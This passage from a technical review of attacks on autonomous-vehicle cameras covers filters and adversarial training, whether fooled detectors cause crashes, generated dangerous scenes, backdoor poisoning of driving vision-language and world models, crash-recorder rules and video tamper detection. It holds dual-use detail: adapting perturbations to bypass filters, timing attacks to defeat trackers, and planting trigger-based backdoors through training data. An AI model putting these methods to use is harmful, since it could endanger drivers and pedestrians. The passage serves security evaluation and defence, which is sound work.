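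Filters did no better for Dolphins in *NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Without a defence, the model scored 45.0 out of 100 on clean video and 40.9 under the strongest attack. All three filters lowered the score under that attack slightly, to 39.3 with JPEG compression, 40.1 with smoothing and 40.6 with bit-depth reduction. The paper's own defence, which detects an attack and adds corrective words to the model's instructions, raised it to 41.7. Its average gain across all attack strengths was about one point. The attack had lowered the score by only about four points, so the test could not show much benefit from any defence.

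Neither team describes an attacker who adapted the perturbation to the filter. Such an attacker can account for the filter by replacing L(x + δ, y) with L(F(x + δ), y), where F is the filter, and then run PGD as before. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, as Bouzidi and colleagues did for the planner's abrupt choice of the highest-scoring path. If the filter is random, the attacker can average over many random versions of it.

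Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can adapt to detectors in a similar way, but doubt they could do so fast enough in a real car. Adapting does add work to every frame, but Zhou and colleagues already fit their unadapted attack into 50 milliseconds by carrying the calculation over from frame to frame. The attacker's limited computing time therefore seems a weak safeguard.

### Training the model to resist

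Robust training, also called adversarial training, prepares the model itself. It looks for the model parameters θ that give the lowest average loss under the worst permitted change:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every change in δ between −ε and ε ]

In robust training, engineers run PGD on each training picture and teach the model to give the right answer anyway. The resistance is in the model itself, so there is no separate filter for the attacker to bypass. But 20 steps of PGD require 20 extra gradient calculations for each training picture. Peng and colleagues consider this impractical for large vision-language models because of the extra computation and because the models get worse on clean pictures. Zhou and colleagues raise similar objections and leave robust training to future work, so neither team measured how much it would help a car.

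The training also covers only the kind of change that engineers choose in advance. A model trained against changes of up to 8/255 may still fail against AFM, which redraws the frame with no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change.

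## Do these attacks change how the vehicle drives?

An attack can fool the perception system in most frames and still leave the vehicle driving normally. Many of the success rates in the research, such as the 94.48% for Hasan and colleagues' removed pedestrians, measure errors in a detector's output, which several more pieces of software process before the vehicle brakes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, call such an error a model-level failure. They call a breach of the vehicle's own requirements, such as a collision, a system-level failure. They searched for research on attacks that alter a vehicle's surroundings and cause system-level failures, and narrowed 9,748 results to 1,125 candidates and finally to 21 papers.

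### Why a missed pedestrian need not cause a crash

The attacker first has to defeat the tracker. Trackers commonly start following an object once the detector has found it in a few consecutive frames and drop it after a number of consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the settings for Baidu's driving system, Apollo, as four detections and six misses.

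Suppose the car is already tracking a pedestrian when an attacker tampers with 100 frames, and the attack has the same independent chance of hiding the pedestrian in each frame. The probability of six misses in a row at some point is about 5% if that chance is 30%, and about 99% if it is 70%. Some trackers drop an object only after a longer run of misses. With a threshold of 40 misses, which Wang and colleagues take from another research paper, even the 70% attack would succeed only about once in 80,000 attempts.

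The planner also provides a margin, because the car can still stop in time if it detects a pedestrian late. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop. If the pedestrian first becomes visible at 45 metres, the attacker has to keep them out of the tracker for about two seconds, while the car covers the first 29 metres. Apollo's tracker would need only four clear frames in a row during that time to pick the pedestrian up.

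*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulates cars that share sensor data, one of which sends false data to another. A phantom car cutting in made the victim brake to 18 km/h, and two attacks that concealed a vehicle blocking the lane ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h. Other attacks failed at different stages. One phantom cut in too far ahead for the planner to treat it as a close vehicle, so the victim kept its speed. One attempt to conceal a blocking vehicle failed because the attacker altered only every second frame, and the vehicle reappeared in its true lane in the frames between.

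### Stop signs that detectors missed and cars obeyed

Wang and colleagues' 2023 study is the best-known test of whether fooling a detector changes how a car drives. It concerns physical attacks, in which printed patterns on a stop sign are meant to hide it from a detector.

The researchers printed full-size signs with patterns from three earlier attacks and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres away. They measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output to match the measured detection rates. The car used a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and OpenPilot's speed controller.

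Across five combinations of attack and detector, the detectors missed the sign about 45% of the time on average, and 71.2% of the time in the most successful case. But the car never crossed the stop line in runs at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The attacks worked mainly at distances where they did not change how the car drove. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the detector YOLO v3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

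The 71.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest ones the detector, YOLO v2, did not find an ordinary stop sign either. Between 5 and 10 metres, the detector found the attacked sign in 90% of frames.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's movement. A sign of real size L at distance D has a size in the picture of

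s = f × L / D

where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a size close to s is proportional to 1/s². A sign therefore spends four times as many frames near 50 pixels as near 100, whereas earlier designers had given all sizes equal weight. The researchers also limited the calculation to the distances that matter, from the farthest point at which the detector can see the sign down to the braking distance.

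| Attack and speed | Sign missed, original | Stop line crossed | Sign missed, redesigned | Stop line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2, 25 mph | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3, 30 mph | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5, 35 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 100% |

The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign less often than the original attack on YOLO v2, yet the car ran the stop line every time. The detectors and speeds differ, but the comparison shows that the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign can be a poor guide to how the car drives. The redesigned attacks did worse at low speed, where the car needs less distance to stop. At 25 mph, the attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in 10% of runs, even after a further adjustment.

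The study's finding of no violations depends on some of its assumptions. The braking distances imply hard braking, at about 6 metres per second squared. When the researchers limited deceleration to 3.4 metres per second squared, the original attack on YOLO v5 at 35 mph succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. The researchers also deleted detections independently in each frame, but real misses probably come in clusters because consecutive frames look alike, and clustered misses make a tracker lose an object.

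The result also does not hold for every physical attack. In the same study, the original version of a printed T-shirt designed to hide its wearer caused collisions in about 47% of runs, and the redesigned version did so in about 82%.

### Does the result carry over to altered video?

A printed pattern has to work from every distance, and Wang and colleagues' prints were generally weakest close up. An attacker who edits the camera stream can calculate a new change for each frame or paint out the sign completely, so the attack need not weaken as the car approaches. The attacker can also start before the tracker has picked up the sign. Zhou and colleagues' cruise-control attack, which adapts to each frame and starts at a chosen moment, caused collisions in simulation. The zero in Wang and colleagues' main result is therefore a poor predictor of how digital attacks would perform.

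A digital attack can also fool the detector without changing how the vehicle drives, because it can fail at the wrong moment. An attack that hides a pedestrian in 94% of frames would almost certainly defeat Apollo's tracker if the failures were scattered. If the failures came in consecutive frames, for instance because the attack program had no clean background for half a second, the tracker could recover the pedestrian.

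*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker therefore has to prevent detection at every moment when the system could store it. With ten such moments and a 90% chance of success at each, the sign would stay hidden only 35% of the time. The same memory could help an attacker who inserts a false sign, since one brief detection might be enough.

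### When the brakes or the driver step in

Even if the planner accepts a false distance or lane position, an emergency brake or an attentive driver can still intervene. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated both interventions with OpenPilot. They changed the software's outputs directly, without altering any pictures, by amounts that earlier attacks had achieved. They made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres further away, bent the planned path by 3%, or did both.

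Without safety measures, all 360 runs under attack ended in an accident. OpenPilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, mostly when the car ahead stopped suddenly. The table gives the share of accidents that each measure prevented on its own.

| Attack | Emergency brake, same false data | Emergency brake, independent sensor | Driver reacting in 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False distance | 19% | 100% | 40% |
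| False steering path | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| Both | 26% | 42% | 69% |

The 100% is much better than in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where almost half of the attacks still succeeded against emergency braking that had its own camera. Chen and colleagues' scenarios started at 50 mph rather than 60, and their simulated brake reacted early. At 50 mph, it applied 90% of its force when a collision was still 5.9 seconds away.

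Steering attacks were harder to stop because the car can leave its lane within a second or two. A driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of these accidents, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. The safety measures could also interfere with each other. Against the combined attack, adding emergency braking and limits on the car's commands lowered the share of prevented accidents from 69% to about 51%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the emergency brake, which had priority and overrode the driver.

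### How an error spreads through the software

An error that lasts long enough can reach the planner as apparently reliable information. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) tested this step on its own. Their simulated car had to find a gap and cross a junction while five other vehicles had the right of way. The researchers inserted errors after the perception stage, where no tracker could filter them out, and compared 9,661 runs with errors to 8,695 normal ones.

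Missing vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind areas, false viewing angles and delays of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Stretching or shrinking all distances by the same proportion made the car pass closer to other vehicles, but it did not crash significantly more often.

The survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues uses a graph to show how errors spread from the sensor to a collision, and under what conditions each error leads to others. The researchers rate an error by how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts, how large it is and how close to the vehicle it appears. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium rating for duration, but a tracker can raise that to high by continuing the error through the frames in which the attack fails. An error generally has to end up close to the vehicle to cause hard braking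 or a collision.

An attack that works on a simplified test system can fail on a full driving system because of details the researchers left out. Earlier researchers fooled a neural network into making false predictions, but Apollo uses that network only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Apollo may also skip prediction for objects that barely move, which would block a published attack that made a parked car appear about to drive off.

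Most of the evidence also leaves out a car's other sensors. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (the car's estimate of its own position), only four had been tested against sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list 12 further attack routes that researchers have hardly explored, including coordinated attacks on camera and LiDAR, and sequences of attacks that could hold a vehicle at a junction indefinitely.

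Three of the 12 attacks were tested on recorded driving data. In the first, the label of a nearby car was changed to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated it as a new object and discarded the car's history, and the new track was too short for the software to predict where the car would go. An attacker could therefore disrupt prediction without hiding anything. In the second, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position led the software to predict that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. In the third, the LiDAR data was delayed by one second, and the detector missed a vehicle ten metres ahead.

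These were single demonstrations without a moving vehicle, so they do not show that a car would have crashed. The survey also excludes attacks over connected-vehicle networks. Its graph helps trace the effects of a false detection, but gives little information about how easily someone could create one by editing the camera stream.

### Tests on small robot cars

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported experiments that, unusually, used real moving vehicles. They worked with two research platforms, a JetRacer (which steers like a car) and a Yahboom X3 (whose wheels let it move sideways), but all the published measurements come from the Yahboom.

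Each trial lasted 13 seconds, including eight seconds under attack, and the researchers ran ten trials for each type of attack. They measured how far the steering value differed from its average in unattacked runs, using the software's own scale rather than degrees. They also recorded how much longer each frame took to process and how far the frame rate fell below its normal 30 frames a second.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
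|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Steering output overwritten | 0.723 | +2% | 0% |
| PGD perturbation | 0.419 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Synthetic road image | 0.342 | +9% | −1% |
| Lane lines projected on the road | 0.274 | −7% | +4% |
| FGSM perturbation | 0.272 | +24% | −21% |
| Noise added to the picture | 0.196 | +8% | −1% |
| Frames dropped | 0.083 | +25% | −75% |
| Frames delayed | 0.067 | +1,317% | −75% |

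Every attack on the camera image changed the steering from normal driving by a statistically significant amount. Overwriting the steering output had the largest effect, but it varied so much between trials that it was not significant. The estimated change in processing time for delayed frames is close to meaningless, because its confidence interval runs from −1,104% to +3,738%.

Nguyen and colleagues' two perturbation attacks were not subtle. They could change a pixel by about 57 of 255 brightness levels, compared with about 4 in Zhou and colleagues' attack. The PGD attack started from random noise across that whole range and then took ten small steps, which together could shift a pixel by only about six levels. Much of its effect may therefore have come from the noise, or from the sharp drop in frame rate caused by computing the attack.

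Dropping or delaying frames barely affected the steering, probably because the robot moved at only one to two metres a second. At 7.5 frames a second, it travels 13 to 27 centimetres between frames. A car at 50 km/h would travel almost two metres.

The robot had only one camera and no defences, and the researchers did not measure how far it strayed from its path, whether it left the lane or whether it hit anything. Their results show that false pictures can change a real machine's steering within seconds, but they do not show how often a road vehicle would crash. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) write in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* that perception attacks still lack a comprehensive evaluation in changing real-world conditions.

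### Has it happened on a public road?

There is no known confirmed case of an attacker altering the camera stream of a vehicle on a public road. The known security incidents are of other kinds. *Connected and Exposed* (2025), a review of the risks of internet-connected vehicles, describes leaks of drivers' location data and several demonstrations by researchers. In 2020, one team put small stickers on a speed-limit sign and got a Tesla to accelerate towards 85 mph in a 35 mph zone. The camera recorded the altered sign correctly. Another team reached a car's control network through its Uconnect entertainment system, without involving the cameras. The misleading signs that Ismail describes fooled a driving model in simulation and on a miniature car.

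Driverless vehicles also make dangerous mistakes when no one is attacking them. Land Line's *Driverless dystopia*, a critical opinion piece from the trucking press, lists cases in which they blocked emergency crews, failed to yield to school buses and hit a student in a crosswalk. It does not report tampering in any of them.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attack that erases a pedestrian from the video can cause the same crash as a detector that misses the pedestrian. If the car stores its video after the point where the attacker changed it, the recording won't show the pedestrian either.

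## What does editing a stored recording achieve?

Editing a stored recording can affect the testing and training of later software and the investigation of crashes. It cannot steer the car that made the recording, because the drive is already over. Someone editing a file also has more time than a live attacker, so even a tool as slow as LangDriveCTRL is fast enough.

### Turning an ordinary drive into a dangerous one

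*SAFEGEN* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits an ordinary recording to put a pedestrian on a collision course with the camera car. The system works backwards from the collision.

A vision-language model examines the recording, along with a depth map and outlines of the objects in it. It picks a frame in which a collision would be plausible, for instance because someone could step out from a hidden spot. It then describes the pedestrian, the area where they should appear and how they get there. An image generator draws the pedestrian, and the program scales the figure to suit the camera and places it on flat ground within that area, at the point with the lowest value of

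time to collision = distance from the camera ÷ speed of the car

The car's speed is the same for every point, so this rule picks the nearest one. Several rounds of inpainting then match the light and shadows.

The result is a false last frame. A video diffusion model then generates every frame between the genuine first frame and this false one. Only the first frame of the finished video is original, so the video is closer to a new video of a real street than to a retouched recording. Liu and colleagues made 850 of these videos from nuScenes, each about eight seconds long.

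They showed the videos to three driving models that answer questions in words. Another vision-language model judged how well each model perceived the danger (P), how badly it misjudged the pedestrian's intentions (A) and how safe its proposed response was (R). The overall score runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score is worse:

score = 0.2 × (10 − P) + 0.3 × A + 0.5 × (10 − R)

For Dolphins, P was 1.26, A was 9.08 and R was 0.88, which gives 9.03. The table compares SafeGen with four earlier ways of generating dangerous scenes.

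| Driving model | Scores with the four earlier methods | Score with SafeGen |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 6.26 to 7.59 | 9.03 |
| DriveLMM-o1 | 4.96 to 7.41 | 7.96 |
| EM-VLM4AD | 8.00 to 9.32 | 9.61 |

SafeGen's average score was 24% above the average for the earlier methods, but its lead over the best of them was small for two of the three models. The comparison also has no scores for the unedited videos. EM-VLM4AD scored at least 8 with every method, so it may answer badly about any video.

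The scenes are also extreme. The time to collision typically drops below half a second. Avoiding the crash would then take a deceleration of 15 to 20 metres per second squared, up to about twice what tyres can manage on a dry road, so a careful driver could avoid it only by spotting the danger earlier. However, thirty licensed drivers who watched the scenes in a driving simulator rated them as more realistic and more threatening than those from one of the earlier methods.

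In *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a planner, so they could measure planned paths instead of written answers. Their system, CompoSIA, separately controls where other objects are, what they look like and how the camera car moves. They used it to edit nuScenes recordings and counted how often the paths chosen by the planner, Epona, led to a collision within the next few seconds. They also used it to regenerate the recordings without edits, to see how much harm the generator did by itself.

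| Video shown to the planner | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 0.35% |
| Regenerated without edits | 0.59% |
| Vehicle ahead given a different appearance | 0.75% |
| Camera car's own movement changed | 1.19% |
| Another vehicle cuts in or appears ahead | 2.89% |

Regenerating the video raised the collision rate by about two-thirds even though nothing in the scene had changed. Regeneration alone therefore accounts for more than half of the increase seen when the appearance of the vehicle ahead was changed. It cannot explain the much larger effect of an added or intruding vehicle. But such a vehicle makes the road more dangerous for any driver, so the higher rate may not reveal a flaw in the planner. SafeGen's results would be easier to interpret with a similar control, since nearly all of each video is generated.

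### What a fixed video cannot show

Both teams ran open-loop tests. If the recorded car drove towards a crossing at a steady 50 km/h and the software under test chose to brake at 6 metres per second squared, the braking car would be 3 metres behind the recorded one after one second and 12 metres behind after two. But the video would still show the view from the recorded car, as though the brakes had failed, so the software's next decision would respond to a situation that it would never have been in.

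A 3D reconstruction, or a generator that can follow a new camera path, can correct the view but cannot show how other people would have reacted. The driver behind might brake, swerve or hit the car, and a pedestrian who sees the car slow down might start to cross. The recording contains only their reactions to what the original car did. When Zhan and colleagues change only the camera car's movement, they deliberately keep the recorded movements of all other vehicles, so a vehicle behind would continue at its recorded speed even if the car in front braked. To simulate people's reactions, engineers need a model of how people drive and walk, and the test is then only as reliable as that model.

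Replay is still a reasonable way to check the software's first decision, such as whether it noticed the pedestrian and planned to brake. This also gives attackers a reason to tamper with test recordings. Someone who wanted faulty software to pass could do the opposite of SafeGen and remove the difficult pedestrians from both the videos and the list of correct answers.

### Planting an error in the training data

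Training on edited recordings can improve a driving model. After Liu and colleagues trained Dolphins further on SafeGen videos, its accuracy on questions about accidents involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users rose from 38.8% to 54.7%. They compared the further-trained model only with the original Dolphins, so some of the gain may come from practice with this type of question.

The same process can plant an error. A model learns from examples that pair an input with the right answer, and an attacker who alters some of these pairs can teach it an extra rule. If every stop sign with a small yellow sticker is labelled "speed limit" in the training data, the model may learn to misread signs with that sticker while reading all others correctly. Security researchers call this rule a backdoor and the sticker its trigger. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model passes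 them. The attacker needs access to the training data but not to any car, and every vehicle that uses the model has the error.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) planted a backdoor in a world model without changing any labels. A world model is a network that predicts the next frames of a video from the previous ones. A second network uses the world model's internal description of the future to plan the car's path.

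The researchers divided front-camera recordings from nuScenes into sequences of eight frames. In a small share of these sequences, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. From these examples, the world model learned to predict that such a rider is about to vanish. They trained the planning network only on unaltered data.

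The table shows the results when the rider appeared in all four frames given to the world model. A plan counted as unsafe if the car kept going when it should have slowed, stopped or yielded.

| Share of training sequences altered | Rider missing from the predicted future | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

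On ordinary footage, the altered models did slightly better than the clean one in both picture quality and path planning, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem. A tester who tried similar figures might have noticed it, because with 5% of the sequences altered, a rider in blue clothes caused both errors in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. The model may have partly learned to recognise figures pasted into a video. Shuai and colleagues inserted the riders in their test videos too, so they have not shown that a real person in a yellow helmet would have the same effect. Their test was also open-loop and covered one driving system with one camera.

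*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also reports that a backdoor becomes more effective as the share of altered data grows. In that attack, a reflection in the picture makes the model give a needlessly long answer, which delays its response. Altering a large share of the data slightly reduced the model's performance on clean data, which could reveal the attack.

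### What must a car record about a crash?

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves measurements from the seconds around a crash. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, does not require carmakers to install one, but sets rules for those that do. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have a compliant recorder, which must save 15 types of data, including speed, throttle and braking. The legal definition of event data, reproduced by the website CustomsMobile, excludes audio and video.

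Under the older rules, a recorder saves speed, throttle and braking data from the five seconds before a crash, at two samples a second. The new rules require 20 seconds at ten samples a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed this change. It will apply to a quarter of each carmaker's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers.

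These measurements can contradict an edited video. If someone erased a pedestrian from the footage, the recorder might still show hard braking where the video shows an empty road. But the data specified by the UN regulation on event data recorders, published on EUR-Lex, do not include the vehicle's identification number or the location, date and time of the crash, so a record does not by itself prove which crash it describes.

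With an automated vehicle, investigators also need to know whether a person or the software was driving. A data storage system for automated driving is meant to record this. Guidance from 2026, summarised by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, calls for a time-stamped entry whenever the automated system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for or starts a fallback response. The storage system must also save the vehicle's movement and sensor data from around the time of a collision.

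Data stores for automated driving are to include images, unlike event data recorders. In April 2026, a correction to the draft of the first global rules for fully automated driving made images mandatory from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a triggering event (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A UN forum approved the rules that June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The adopted version, Regulation 185, includes amended recording specifications (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In the United States, NHTSA wrote in May 2026 that it regards the data store and the event data recorder as separate systems. It would have to consider a rule on the data store if the United States voted for a global one.

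### Who protects the record?

The US recorder rules do more to prevent data loss than manipulation. The data must survive standard crash tests, and downloading it leaves the original in the recorder's memory unchanged. An investigator who suspects that someone edited a downloaded copy can therefore download the data again and compare, as long as the recorder still exists, but this does not help if someone has changed the memory itself. US law also makes the car's owner or lessee the owner of the data, so the person who controls the data may also be the driver it records.

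A group within the engineering association IEEE warned NHTSA that outsiders could delete or obtain the data through the car's diagnostic port. It asked the agency to adopt a standard that locks the data with encrypted digital keys. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond the rule change under discussion. It did not decide whether cars need such a lock.

*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, lists preventing tampering among the aims of the data store in automated vehicles. In *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), OICA, the international association of carmakers, objected that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping had no common rules for making the data available and retrieving them. Some countries also wanted the store to include extra data, such as location.

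### Missing data or altered data?

A gap in the record does not prove tampering. An event data recorder constantly overwrites a temporary memory and saves the contents only if the crash is severe enough or sets off a device such as an airbag. Hitting a pedestrian may not trigger a save. If the crash cuts the power, the recorder needs enough backup energy to finish saving.

The recording can also be too short. In a study for NHTSA, researchers found that five seconds of data did not include the start of the driver's evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road.

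Data can even be missing because of a carmaker's decision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, told NHTSA that carmakers might disable some recorders if the longer recording time became compulsory in 2027. The agency gave this risk as one reason for the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the change needed only minor software updates and a little more memory.

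An altered record can look complete, so an investigator needs something to compare it with, such as the original memory, an earlier copy or data from another device. Deletion is harder to identify because an erased record leaves the same gap as a power failure, unless a log shows that the record once existed.

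## Can tampering be detected from the video itself?

A defender who has only the video can check the data that come with each frame, such as its number and time, and look for signs of editing in the picture. Neither check needs a secret key or a second sensor. In published tests, these checks caught crude attacks well but often missed small edits. They also raise false alarms, which add up quickly at 20 frames a second.

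### What a car can check while driving

Peri and Wool wrote seven detectors for the camera stream in their test car. Four read the data sent with each frame, and three compare each picture with the one before it. The table shows how the detectors responded when the attack tool stopped the camera and repeatedly sent the same picture of a stop sign.

| Detector | What raises an alarm | Response to the repeated stop sign |
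|---|---|---|
| Constant settings | A change in frame size or colour format | None, because the tool copied the settings |
| Frame number | A number too far from the expected one | Alarm only when the real camera came back |
| Timestamp | A jump in the stated time | Alarm at the start and end |
| Timestamp rate | Stated times that do not match a separate clock | Alarm, because the frames arrived faster than their timestamps implied |
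| Near-identical frames | Too little difference between two pictures | Alarm throughout |
| Colour histogram | Too large a change in the mix of colours | Alarm at the start and end |
| Optical flow | Too large an error in following points from frame to frame | Alarm at the start and end |

The detector for near-identical frames averages the squared difference in brightness between frames over all pixels. When the car is moving, this average should never be close to zero. The histogram detector counts how many pixels have each combination of hue and saturation, and ignores brightness so that changes in lighting matter less. The optical flow detector finds corners in the scene, such as the corner of a window, and searches for them in the next frame.

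An attacker can avoid many of these alarms with a little more work. The tool can read the current frame number and time from the stream and continue both sequences, and it can send moving footage instead of a still image. The frame-number detector raised a false alarm when the network lost a packet, so a defender has to allow some gaps in the numbering.

If the attacker replaces only a stripe or patch, the camera keeps running and each frame has its genuine number, time and size, so the four detectors that check these data would find nothing wrong. But the false packets have to arrive before the genuine ones, so the computer should receive two packets with the same number. Peri and Wool did not test a detector for such duplicates, though one seems an obvious addition. An attacker who could discard the genuine packets would evade such a detector.

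### Why small patches escape

Peri and Wool tested the histogram and optical flow detectors on 10,000 pairs of consecutive frames from their own car and 100,000 pairs from BDD100K, a public driving video dataset. They scored each genuine pair, then inserted a stop sign or a red light into the second frame and scored the pair again.

| Injection | Colour histogram | Optical flow |
|---|---|---|
| Full frame | Few errors | Few errors |
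| Stripe | Acceptable | Very poor |
| Patch | No better than guessing on BDD100K | No better than guessing on BDD100K |

On full frames from the researchers' own car, the histogram detector made no errors with the stop sign. The picture with the red light was harder to detect. The detector missed fewer than 1% of these attacks only at settings where more than 5% of genuine frames caused a false alarm. Optical flow did badly on stripes because few of the points it tracks lie in the top tenth of the frame.

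Both detectors reduce the whole frame to a single score, and a patch changes very little of the frame. A sign of 135 by 135 pixels would cover 0.8% of it. Cars, trees and shadows change far more of the picture between ordinary frames, so the patch makes no noticeable difference to the score.

The histogram detector could still pick out some patches containing a stop sign in Peri and Wool's own recordings. They filmed these around their university in spring daylight, whereas BDD100K covers many places, different weather, and both day and night. Ordinary changes between frames are probably more varied in BDD100K and hide the patch better. A detector could compare small blocks of the picture instead, but then every car that drove into a block might set it off.

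### Changing the frame width at random

An attacker can study all of these detectors in advance, so Peri and Wool propose a defence with a random element. Before each frame, a unit beside the driving computer sets the camera to a slightly different frame width, then checks whether the frame that arrives has that width.

The Bayer colour pattern repeats every two pixels, so the width has to change in steps of two. With b random bits per frame, the unit can choose among 2^b widths. Two bits allow widths of 1936, 1934, 1932 or 1930 pixels. With three bits, the unit removes at most 14 columns, which people hardly notice.

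Suppose an attacker injects full frames that always have the same width. The chance that this width matches a particular request is 1/2^b, so the chance of a mismatch is 1 − 1/2^b. Because the camera sometimes carries out a request one frame late, the unit accepts either of the last two widths it asked for. It catches a false frame only if the frame matches neither:

detection probability = (1 − 1/2^b)²

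With one bit, this is ½ × ½, or 25%. The table compares the formula with the results from the test car.

| Random bits | Predicted | Measured, by road type and time of day | Measured, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16% to 19% | 17% |
| 2 | 56% | 39% to 44% | 43% |
| 3 | 77% | 69% to 75% | 73% |

Every value Peri and Wool measured is below the theoretical prediction, and with one bit the defence caught a third fewer frames than predicted. They write that the results closely match the theory, and they do not explain the gap.

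Stripes and patches do not trigger this check, because the frame around them is genuine and has the right width. If the false rows have the wrong width, though, each row starts slightly further out of place than the one above, which slants the sign. The shift can also mix up the colours and turn a red sign green. The object detector then usually fails to recognise the sign. Only one width is right for each frame, so with b bits the chance of spoiling the sign is 1 − 1/2^b, or 50%, 75% and 87.5% for one, two and three bits. Most of the signs that the detector still recognised despite a mismatch were only two pixels off.

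### How long would an attacker have to wait?

By Peri and Wool's estimate, an attacker needs at least 52 successful frames in a row to stop the car when the camera sends 20 frames a second. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts before r successes in a row is

1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pʳ = (1 − pʳ) / ((1 − p) × pʳ)

For a stripe or patch and one random bit, p is 1/2, and the formula gives a wait of about 9 × 10¹⁵ frames, or 14 million years of video. Peri and Wool put it at about 15 million years. For full frames, p is 3/4 because the unit accepts two widths, so the wait drops to 12.6 million frames, or about a week.

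Even a week is an overestimate, because the attempts are not independent for full frames. Each requested width counts in two consecutive checks, so a false frame width that matches one request passes both. Allowing for this overlap, the average wait with one bit is just under five hours. In the test car, the measured pass rate for false frames with one bit was 83%. At that rate, the formula gives a wait of about an hour.

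Three bits make the defence far stronger, raising the average wait for full frames to about two trillion years even with the overlap. In the road tests with three bits, the longest undetected run was four full frames, and the longest run of recognised signs was three frames for both stripes and patches. The camera recorded five frames a second in these tests. At 20 frames a second, runs of these lengths would last 0.2 and 0.15 seconds.

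These figures apply only to an attacker who does not know the requested width. Peri and Wool acknowledge that an attacker who reads the requests can defeat the defence by preparing one version of the false picture for each width, which takes only eight versions with three bits.

They assume that the attacker can change the video but has no access to the commands sent to the camera. This seems inconsistent with their own full-frame attack, in which the tool sends stop and start commands to the camera. The packet that opens each frame also contains the frame's width, and it arrives before any pixels. An attacker with a set of prepared stripes might therefore be able to pick the right one without reading the commands.

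If the car pulls over whenever it detects tampering, a thief can make it stop safely just by triggering the tampering detector.

### Can forensic software find a removed pedestrian?

Forensic software examines pictures for traces of editing. Hasan and colleagues removed pedestrians from their intersection videos, then ran three pretrained programs, DeCLIP, MVSS-Net++ and PSCC-Net, on the original and altered frames. Each program scored every frame on how likely it was to be manipulated, and frames that scored above a threshold counted as manipulated.

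The researchers chose the threshold that produced the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged frames that really are manipulated, with recall, the share of manipulated frames that the program flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also reported the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Shahriar and colleagues used the same kind of score for their delay detectors.

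| Program | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCLIP | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| MVSS-Net++ | About 0.50 | About 0.6 | 0.38 to 0.49 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.48 |

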